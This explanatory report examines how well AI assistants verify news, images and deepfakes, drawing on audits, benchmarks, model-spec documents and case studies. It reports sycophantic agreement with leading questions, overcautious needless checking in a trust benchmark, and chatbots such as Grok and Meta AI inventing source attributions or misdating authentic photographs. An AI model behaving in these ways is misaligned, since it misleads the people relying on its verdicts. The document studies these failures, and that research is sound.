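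An assistant could handle citations in a similar way. One model would write down what the passage establishes, without seeing the claim, and another would compare that summary with the claim. If a news agency reported that police were investigating a video, the second model should reject the report as support for "police confirmed the video is fake". News reports are much vaguer than mathematics, though. In one study that Gavi cites, even human fact-checkers agreed only 64% of the time. The procedure also can't establish whether the source is right or whether the assistant ignored a better one.

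### When the user suggests the answer

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Calibration tests usually use neutral questions, but worried people often ask leading ones. For example, someone who doubts an authentic video may ask, "This is fake, right?"

Suppose that an assistant, asked neutrally, accepts 95% of authentic clips and 20% of fakes. If the user suggests an answer, it simply agrees 30% of the time and otherwise judges as before. (These numbers are invented, to show how the wording matters.)

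| Question | Authentic clips accepted (H) | Fakes accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this real or fake?" | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| "This is fake, right?" | 66.5% | 14% | 1.51 | +0.33 |
| "This is real, right?" | 96.5% | 44% | 1.96 | −0.83 |

The suspicious question raises the share of authentic clips called fake from 5% to 33.5%. A "fake" verdict is 16 times as likely for a fake clip as for an authentic one after a neutral question, but only 2.6 times as likely after the suspicious question, which makes it much weaker evidence. The user can't see this difference because the verdict is worded the same way in both cases.

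Sycophancy would therefore deepen whatever error a person already leans toward, confirming the doubts of blanket skeptics and the beliefs of credulous people. If someone asks "This is fake, right?" and the assistant replies that the clip is authentic, sycophancy can't have produced that verdict. In this example, a verdict that contradicts the user is as good as the answer to a neutral question.

A direct test would ask an assistant all three questions about the same authentic and fake clips, in separate conversations, and compare the probabilities it gives. The suggestion must contain no new information. "Right?" adds almost none, but "I was in that café and this never happened" is testimony that an assistant should give some weight.

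One result from Michael and colleagues comes fairly close. They showed models 2,000 answers to questions, about half of them deliberately wrong, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident, meaning they tended to accept the answers they were shown. This isn't sycophancy, because no user had endorsed the answers, but an endorsement would hardly make the models more critical.

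### Deciding whether to check again

An assistant also has to decide how far to rely on others, including detectors, search tools and other AI systems. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which a model works with partners who sometimes fail. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a check, help the partner or take over. The instructions state all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

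GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

Models often made the mistake of checking needlessly. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test a partner before starting, and in 32 of them testing wasn't worth the price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Over half of the needless tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Models also skipped useful tests, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 useful tests.

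A check is useful only if its result could change what the assistant does. If an assistant is 95% sure that a clip is authentic, and another detector could only move that confidence to 85% or 98%, the assistant will give the same verdict either way. Running the detector would keep the user waiting and might make a settled matter look doubtful.

Some models responded to evidence but were too cautious throughout. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was the basic contract after a partner's success and a stricter one after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the stricter contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. In the terms used for human readers, they had discernment but a biased threshold.

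Sonnet readily bought tests, but it rarely chose ordinary work that would also provide information. In one scenario, following a single adviser's route showed whether that adviser was right, while reserving both advisers' routes showed only that at least one had worked. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first but cost more over the three rounds. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet chose the informative option once and Haiku never did. A verifier that only blends two detectors' results has a similar problem, because it may never identify which detector is unreliable.

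Better probabilities didn't reliably produce better decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave Haiku the exact probability that each partner was reliable, given the evidence so far. Haiku then corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. An assistant with a good Brier score may therefore still act poorly on its own uncertainty. Real assistants face a harder task, because nobody tells them how reliable a detector is on a compressed clip from a war zone.

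### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes close to the idea of calibrated trust. Under it, people may depend on an AI for information as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable and their trust is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code therefore needn't learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their own skills should get a different kind of help.

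OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's own decisions. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", it writes that its models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them, clarify uncertain details, and give critical feedback. This supports an assistant that shows evidence, but it gives less guidance on when a user may reasonably stop checking.

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should convey exactly as much confidence as it has, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and criticises unnecessary caveats. An assistant that followed this guidance would not add "AI can fake anything now" to a well-supported verdict.

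OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules from February 2025, with "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), context can implicitly override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. A model might therefore leave out a statement of doubt when a user brusquely demands a yes or no, but it shouldn't agree with a user just because they ask a leading question. OpenAI has since revised the document, so the levels may have changed.

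Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be even-handed on contested subjects, which can conflict with calibration. If the evidence that a recording is authentic is overwhelming, giving equal space to people who call it fake misleads the reader. Anthropic largely avoids this conflict by asking for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and for factual accuracy even on politically sensitive topics. OpenAI's rules include both assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Whether a recording is authentic is a question of fact, so the first rule seems to fit better, even when the argument about the recording is political.

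## Audits, surveys and cases from real use

Company rules describe only intended behavior, so auditors test how assistants behave in practice by questioning products on the market and grading the answers. Several well-known audits include only questions about false claims, so they would miss an assistant that doubts too much.

### Audits that ask about false claims

In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. The testers asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

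To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with a correct reply, analyse the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure. By this strict standard, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In one answer that fell short, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

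NPR also put the questions to search engines. The chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. People who give up on chatbots over mistakes may therefore switch to a source that leaves more falsehoods unchallenged.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, when asked about 10 false claims in January 2026, repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. According to The Decoder, ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested earlier repeated falsehoods 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers were debunks, those rose from 51% to 65%. Whether this was progress depends on how heavily falsehoods are weighted. If each debunk earns a point and each falsehood loses one,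 the score per 100 questions falls from 33 to 30. If each falsehood loses three points, the score falls from −3 to −40.

For an audit published in August 2026, Full Fact's staff asked several models about fake content and false claims that they were already checking, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some errors came after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, when a chatbot with web search could have found the answer.

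The tests by NPR and NewsGuard measure how often a verifier misses a falsehood, but not how often it calls a true story false. An assistant that called every story false would therefore do very well in them.

### Audits that ask about ordinary news

The largest of these audits, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used everyday news questions. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

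The EBU found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of these answers were false. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of the answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The study followed a first round that the BBC published in February 2025, and the EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis.

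Because these questions were about real events, an assistant that wrongly denied that an event had happened would presumably have lost marks for accuracy. But the headline figures don't separate such denials from other mistakes, so they don't give a false-alarm rate either.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark that tests consistency as well as accuracy. For ten weeks, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day and graded the answers on a selection of topics, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive questions. Some gave outdated figures or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Repeating the questions daily is useful because asking each one once can't distinguish a chatbot that is always right from one that happened to be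 right that day.

| Audit | Sample | What counted as a failure | Could it reveal false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions on 15 false stories | Failing any of three tests | No |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims | Repeating the claim | No |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fake content and false claims it was checking | A major error | Hardly |
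| EBU, October 2025 | Four assistants, over 3,000 news answers | A significant problem of accuracy, sourcing or another kind | Yes, but not as a separate figure |
| Full Fact benchmark | 22 questions, daily for ten weeks | Falling short on any of five criteria | Partly |

### Why an audit can't give an overall error rate

Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were rare and didn't represent normal use. This is true of most audits, because auditors look for questions that are likely to expose errors. An assistant's overall error rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose a hypothetical assistant gets 25% of questions about state propaganda wrong and 3% of all others. If one question in 100 is about propaganda, its overall error rate is 3.2%. If half of them are, it is 14%. An audit using only propaganda questions would find an error rate of 25% in both cases.

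Full Fact recorded 39 errors, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions asked. Even with that number, the rate would apply only to claims that a fact-checker had thought worth checking.

The rate of unsupported content also depends on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for *The New York Times* that found 37% to 56% of answers from the same product were unsupported, depending on the model. These figures are closer than they look. If an answer makes five claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about 45% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

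People also don't all get the same answer. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers are studying this variation and think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. An auditor who asks from one account may get answers that many voters don't.

Audits are still useful for comparing products on identical questions and for finding faults to fix. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, so repeating those questions would make the product look better than it is.

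### Authentic images that chatbots assigned to other events

Individual cases show that false alarms happen, but not how common they are. Grok called Netanyahu's café video a deepfake, although the footage was authentic. In three other cases, a chatbot accepted that an image was real but attributed it to the wrong time or place.

On February 28, 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labeled it AI-generated, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* says that Gemini and Grok reportedly identified it as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers then verified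 where the photograph had been taken, and it was authentic. Carnegie Endowment writes that the burden of proving that the deaths and grief were real had fallen on the victims.

A deepfake detector could have helped rebut the accusation that AI made the picture, but it could not have corrected the chatbots' error, because an authentic photograph from Turkey would pass the same test. Correcting the error required evidence of where the picture was taken.

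In the next case, an X user asked Grok the leading question of whether a photograph of a girl in Gaza was "from 2014" and whether the account that had posted it was propagandist. Grok agreed about the date and replied that the picture showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks". Another user only asked it to identify the photograph and got the same story, with a named Reuters photographer and an exact date. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, an investigation by the Australian news agency AAP, found the claims false. By then the error had spread widely, and people were citing Grok as evidence. Grok corrected itself in some replies and apologised.

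Sycophancy could explain the first answer but not the second, since the second user hadn't suggested anything. The photographer's name and date made matters worse because they are the kind of evidence a careful reader looks for, but they belonged to a different picture.

In the third case, people relied on Grok to claim that the US channel MSNBC had passed off 2017 footage as being from 2025. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, from That's Nonsense, shows how anyone could have checked this. Video of the 2017 Women's March, held in the same location, looks similar, but the trees have a different amount of foliage. Local broadcasters also filmed the 2025 event.

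All three errors may have started from a resemblance between rows of graves, frightened children or crowds in the same place. Looking for an old picture with a new caption is sensible, because AI-made fakes are only about a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). But an assistant that thinks it has found the original should show it next to the disputed image. Anyone could then have seen that the Gaza and Iraq pictures showed different girls.

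The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that people were wrongly flagging real images as false within five days of the start of the Iran war. This fits an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues, in which a warning about deepfakes made people more suspicious of an authentic video. The cases in the report also involved a chatbot, which turned vague suspicion into a specific false claim that people could quote.

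### Checking posts on X

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025 and had a language model sort them by purpose. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18% of them and asked for other information in 37%. Most replies reached only a small audience, but the Gaza case shows that some reach many more people once others repeat them.

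About 77% of the users in the sample had tagged Grok only once. Some of them may have asked again in exchanges the researchers didn't sample, so we can't conclude that most people tried it and gave up.

#### Agreement with human fact-checkers

An early version of the paper by Renault and colleagues compared the Grok and Perplexity bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the bot on X and didn't clearly differ from the humans. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

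These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Professionals agree on only six posts in ten, and much of their disagreement is probably about how to rate posts that are partly true. The two bots show the same pattern. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged, while one called a post true and the other called it false in just 13.6% of cases.

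The chatbots that He and colleagues tested judged most headlines correctly, but those headlines had settled answers, which posts on X often lack. Accuracy is therefore probably lower in everyday use than in that experiment, though higher than the agreement figures suggest.

Published fact-checks help chatbots in everyday use too. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, and finds that some were accurate. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is usually the case in the first hours of a war.

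#### Who asks which bot

Renault and colleagues found that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse is true for Perplexity. They also found that people in both parties more often request checks on posts by Republicans, and that both bots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Usage on X suggests that the partisan split over Grok in the same researchers' experiment also affects which verifier people choose. If so, a bot's reputation with one party will partly determine who sees its corrections, however accurate they are.

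#### What users ask and what they get

Wack and Warren found that about 5% of the answered requests in their sample concerned whether an image or video was authentic, while nearly 90% concerned whether a stated fact was true. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", and someone worried about a deepfake is more likely to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?".

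Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. The median correction from Community Notes volunteers, among those that were displayed, appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. About 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Most users therefore got a verdict they couldn't easily check, whereas participants in the better experiments had documents in front of them.

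The volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample that they thought were accurate. Other volunteers marked these notes "Helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (61% of ratings against 50%). X displayed none of the vouching notes, so readers saw only notes that called a post misleading.

Grok may be displacing Community Notes, which is slower. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found fewer notes, ratings and contributors in the three months after Grok's launch than they had projected from earlier trends. Other changes on X could have caused the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues found that a question to Grok about a post didn't predict whether volunteers would later correct it.

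### Doubt about recordings in Sudan

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied comments on X about recordings from Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted audio in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Among 106 of the most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust.

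The other recording was authentic. It leaked in 2023 and embarrassed a politician, Mubarak Ardol, who claimed that his opponents had made it with AI. This was a clear attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, but 91.4% of the 105 comments expressed distrust of his claim and only 1.9% accepted it.

Most commenters rejected a fake and most rejected a false claim of fakery, but their reasons suggest less discernment than these results do. Only about 10% of the reasons for distrusting the fake audio mentioned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives. Another 16% came from people who believed the recording but disputed the presenter's interpretation of it. Mohamed counted these comments as distrust, so the 82.1% includes some people whom the deepfake deceived.

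In Ardol's case, the most common reason for believing the recording was real was that AI couldn't imitate several people talking over each other, with inside jokes and local slang. That was a fair argument in 2023 but is a poor one now. Dislike of Ardol also made people more likely to believe the recording, and would have done so equally if it had been fake.

The Sudanese result doesn't refute the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, in which false denials of written reports raised support for politicians. The experiments compared people who saw a denial with people who didn't, whereas comments show only how some people reacted after seeing one. The most-liked comments under a disliked politician's post are also likely to be hostile.

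A Beam Reports survey gives stronger evidence of doubt. Early in the war, a rumour spread that Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, had died, and supporters of the army dismissed later videos of him as AI-made. Of the 378 people surveyed, all of whom had seen one of those videos, 47.4% either distrusted it or weren't sure about it.

This is far more doubt than a short warning produced in most experiments, but the figure combines disbelief with uncertainty. Wegmann and colleagues found that people may decline to call a video unaltered and still find it credible. Many Sudanese also had a reason to want the rumour to be true, and a third of the people surveyed said they had felt happy when they heard it. Mohamed attributes much of the doubt to such motives, which fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are most skeptical of true news when it goes against their side.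 On this evidence, people doubted selectively, rejecting recordings they disliked and believing ones that suited them, so an assistant that reassured them about video in general would not address the cause of their doubt.

### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys show how many people this could affect. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries. In the previous week, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news, but 57% had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine, often without asking for them.

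Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% said they trusted the answers. This figure can't be applied to the whole public, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. Trust also doesn't seem to be the main reason people use it. When asked why they did, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

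This matches the experiment in which researchers at NASA trusted a model less after seeing its evidence but did not change any more of its text. If people use an assistant because it is quick, a design that lowers their trust may not change how much they rely on it.

Stated plans are also a poor guide to behavior. In a poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to fact-check claims. Renault and colleagues found that fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X. Both figures can be right, because someone who checks one claim a month would count toward the 43%.

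People also report little checking of the AI itself. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also checked little, opening a source only about a quarter of the time, but most people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues read the evidence when it was one click away. Surveys about today's products can't show how much people would check if checking were that easy.

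Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how fabricated answers had affected their trust in language models. Of these, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some described something close to calibrated trust. One participant, for example, would trust ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right.

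The researchers conclude that fabricated answers lead to trust that depends on context, not to blanket mistrust. The survey responses are consistent with that but don't establish it. Someone whose trust didn't change might be well calibrated because they were already cautious, or badly calibrated because they ignored a clear error, and the survey didn't test whether participants could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Participants were also recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and 82% already knew that models make things up.

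For a few of those who didn't know, the questionnaire had a similar effect to the deepfake warnings in the experiments. It included an example of a fabricated answer, and one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another wondered about giving up ChatGPT. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether that person did.

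## How users can judge the verifiers

Users usually ask an assistant questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't easily tell whether its answer is right. Someone who asks whether a clip from a distant war is authentic, for example, doesn't already know the truth and so can't compare the verdict with it. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

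Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- appraisals of their expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Magnus considers five methods people use to judge claims they find online. They can consider the authority of the source, whether the writing sounds expert, or whether the claim is plausible. They can also test the source on topics they already know, or consult several sources. Magnus argues that chatbots undermine all five methods. However, the main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and today's assistants can search the web and cite what they find.

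### Arguments, style and plausibility

In Goldman's account, an argument helps laypeople directly if they can check its premises and see that the premises support the conclusion. It helps indirectly if they can't judge the premises but notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only be a sign of good coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

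The indirect kind of evidence is nearly worthless with an assistant, because it can answer any objection in seconds whether it is right or wrong. Magnus argues that style also fails as a guide, because people who write fluently about a subject usually know something about it, but the same isn't true of chatbots. This still holds for assistants that cite sources, since citations are part of how experts write.

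However, direct evidence has improved. A user who knows nothing about video forensics can compare a café's own photographs of a visit with the disputed clip and see that they match.

Magnus thinks plausibility is useful only for rejecting answers. ChatGPT once attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an idea in the philosophy of science, to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone could see from the name that this was wrong. But a plausible answer might be a guess, and Magnus argues that chatbots don't distinguish guesses from assertions. That reason is weaker now, because the best models' stated confidence somewhat predicts whether they are right. But users benefit only if the assistant displays that confidence.

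### Authority, credentials and interests

Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only language. Asking it for quotations, which should be looked up in a database, is like asking a program trained on chess commentary for chess moves. That objection no longer applies to passages an assistant retrieves and quotes, but it still has some force against what the assistant writes without a source.

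Benchmark scores and certificates from testing bodies are the closest things an assistant has to a degree. A degree stays informative for years because people keep much of what they learned, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and keep the name. A score or certificate that doesn't state the version may therefore describe a product that no longer exists.

A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An assistant has no salary to protect, but its developer has products to sell and governments to deal with, so users have a reason to discount the assistant's verdicts on its developer. For most clips, though, the developer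 has no obvious stake, so knowing its interests won't help users judge the verdict.

### Why agreement among models is weak confirmation

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand followers agreeing adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second person's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

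The same calculation works for two assistants. Suppose 10% of the clips people ask about are fake, and the first assistant labels as fake 80% of the fake clips and 10% of the authentic ones. A clip it labels as fake then has a 47% chance of being fake. The table shows how a second "fake" verdict changes that chance (the numbers are invented).

| Second assistant | Also says "fake" when the first is right | Also says "fake" when the first is wrong | Chance the clip is fake |
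|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 80% | 10% | 88% |
| Shares many of the first one's errors | 90% | 60% | 57% |
| Follows the first, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 47% |

Real assistants probably belong near the middle row. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and those that search may open the same mistaken article. Gemini and Grok both reportedly said the authentic photograph of graves in Minab came from a disaster in another country. Magnus concludes that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once.

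In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who tended to consult other AI tools besides the chatbot provided gave more correct answers, while opening more ordinary websites made no clear difference. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so the advantage may come from differences between people rather than from the tools. The researchers also set the chatbot to give wrong answers half the time, including on a question that chatbots usually get right. A second assistant could correct those errors more often than in ordinary use, where both tend to fail on the same hard questions.

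Disagreement between assistants is more useful to a user than agreement, because when two assistants contradict each other, the user knows that at least one is wrong and to look further.

Magnus also asks why anyone who consults traditional sources would need the chatbot as well. An assistant that searches can find those sources faster, but the user or the assistant still has to check that they are independent, because three news sites that rewrote the same agency report count as one source.

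### Testing an assistant on familiar topics

If a source is right about everything a person already knows, it would be a strange coincidence if it became unreliable exactly where that person's knowledge ends. Magnus thinks this reasoning works for most sources but can fail badly for chatbots. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed argument about values in science, but then made things up about the related but obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT said it had no information, so the earlier questions about inductive risk had helped cause the error.

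Searching may have reduced that problem, but it also makes old hoaxes a misleading test. An assistant can look up what fact-checkers have already explained, so a user who tests it this way will overestimate how well it can judge a clip that appeared an hour ago.

Users may not learn about false alarms through long use either. Levy points out that a driver can tell whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a user who believes a fake may later hear from a friend or a newspaper that it was fake, but a user who dismisses an authentic clip because the assistant called it fake may never learn of the mistake, because they have lost interest in the clip.

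### What people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Laypeople can't predict an eclipse, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people use track records.

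Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a GPT model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the model built a track record, for example by always being right or always being wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

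| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched to the model's answer after it had always been right | Switched after it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

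People who got feedback relied much more on the assistant that had been right. The assistant's record made no clear difference to people who got no feedback, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned who got feedback.

Even without feedback, people in the second experiment rejected more of the wrong assistant's answers during the first four conversations, and afterwards rated it as wrong more often than the accurate one. But they didn't apply what they had noticed to the fifth question, when they were unsure and had little knowledge of their own to check the argument against. People are usually in that position when they consult an assistant. Across the experiments, participants who were 50% confident were about as easy to move toward a false answer as toward a true one, whereas at 90% confidence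 true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

Feedback could also mislead people. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. An assistant with a perfect record until then talked 67% of people out of a correct belief, compared with 38% when they had no feedback on its record. People had learned how much to trust the assistant in general, but not how to spot when it was wrong. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become better calibrated but still lacked specificity.

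Feedback affected trust mainly by lowering it. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, 83% of people accepted the model's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any record. After four correct answers, 90% did, which was not clearly higher. When only half of its earlier answers had been right, 55% did. If this holds outside the experiment, publishing assistants' records would lower trust in bad ones more than it would raise trust in good ones.

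The sessions were short and offered no reward for accuracy, and the models misled people because they were instructed to. The feedback was also unusually good, since it was immediate, certain and about the participant's own question. A published error rate is less direct, though Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. An assistant could provide feedback more like that in the laboratory by telling users when one of its earlier answers to them has proved right or wrong.

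#### A friendly manner

A chatbot's manner can affect how much people rely on it, even when that manner is unrelated to its accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts were the same.

A chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to whether people checked other sources. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. When the chatbot was wrong, though, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer.

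Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this happened with wrong answers. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may just have made people more inclined to agree with any answer. Warmth had no clear effect on overall accuracy. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. Most users are therefore unlikely to correct for warmth, so a developer who wants calibrated trust should keep the tone the same whether the evidence is strong or weak.

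### Error rates that users could rely on

No single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, as Magnus argues, so a usable record needs several. The most important distinction is between false alarms and misses. In a hypothetical example, two verifiers each judge 1,000 clips, 900 of which are fake.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake, out of 900 | 882 | 810 |
| Authentic clips called authentic, out of 100 | 30 | 90 |
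| Accuracy on this test | 91.2% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 2% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 70% | 10% |
| Accuracy if 900 of the 1,000 clips were authentic | 36.8% | 90% |

Verifier A scores higher on accuracy even though it calls most authentic clips fake. Anyone who used it on an ordinary news feed would soon doubt nearly everything. Users can see this problem by checking two error rates, the share of authentic clips called fake and the share of fake clips called authentic. They can apply these rates to any mixture of clips. A verifier's record should also include the number of times it declined to answer.

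Measuring error rates for each topic and version takes many test clips. If a verifier wrongly flags 5 of 100 authentic clips, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 50 errors in 1,000 clips, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. Testing 100 authentic clips on each of ten topics would give a good overall false-alarm rate but only a rough one for each topic. Testers would also need an equal number of fakes to measure how often the verifier misses them.

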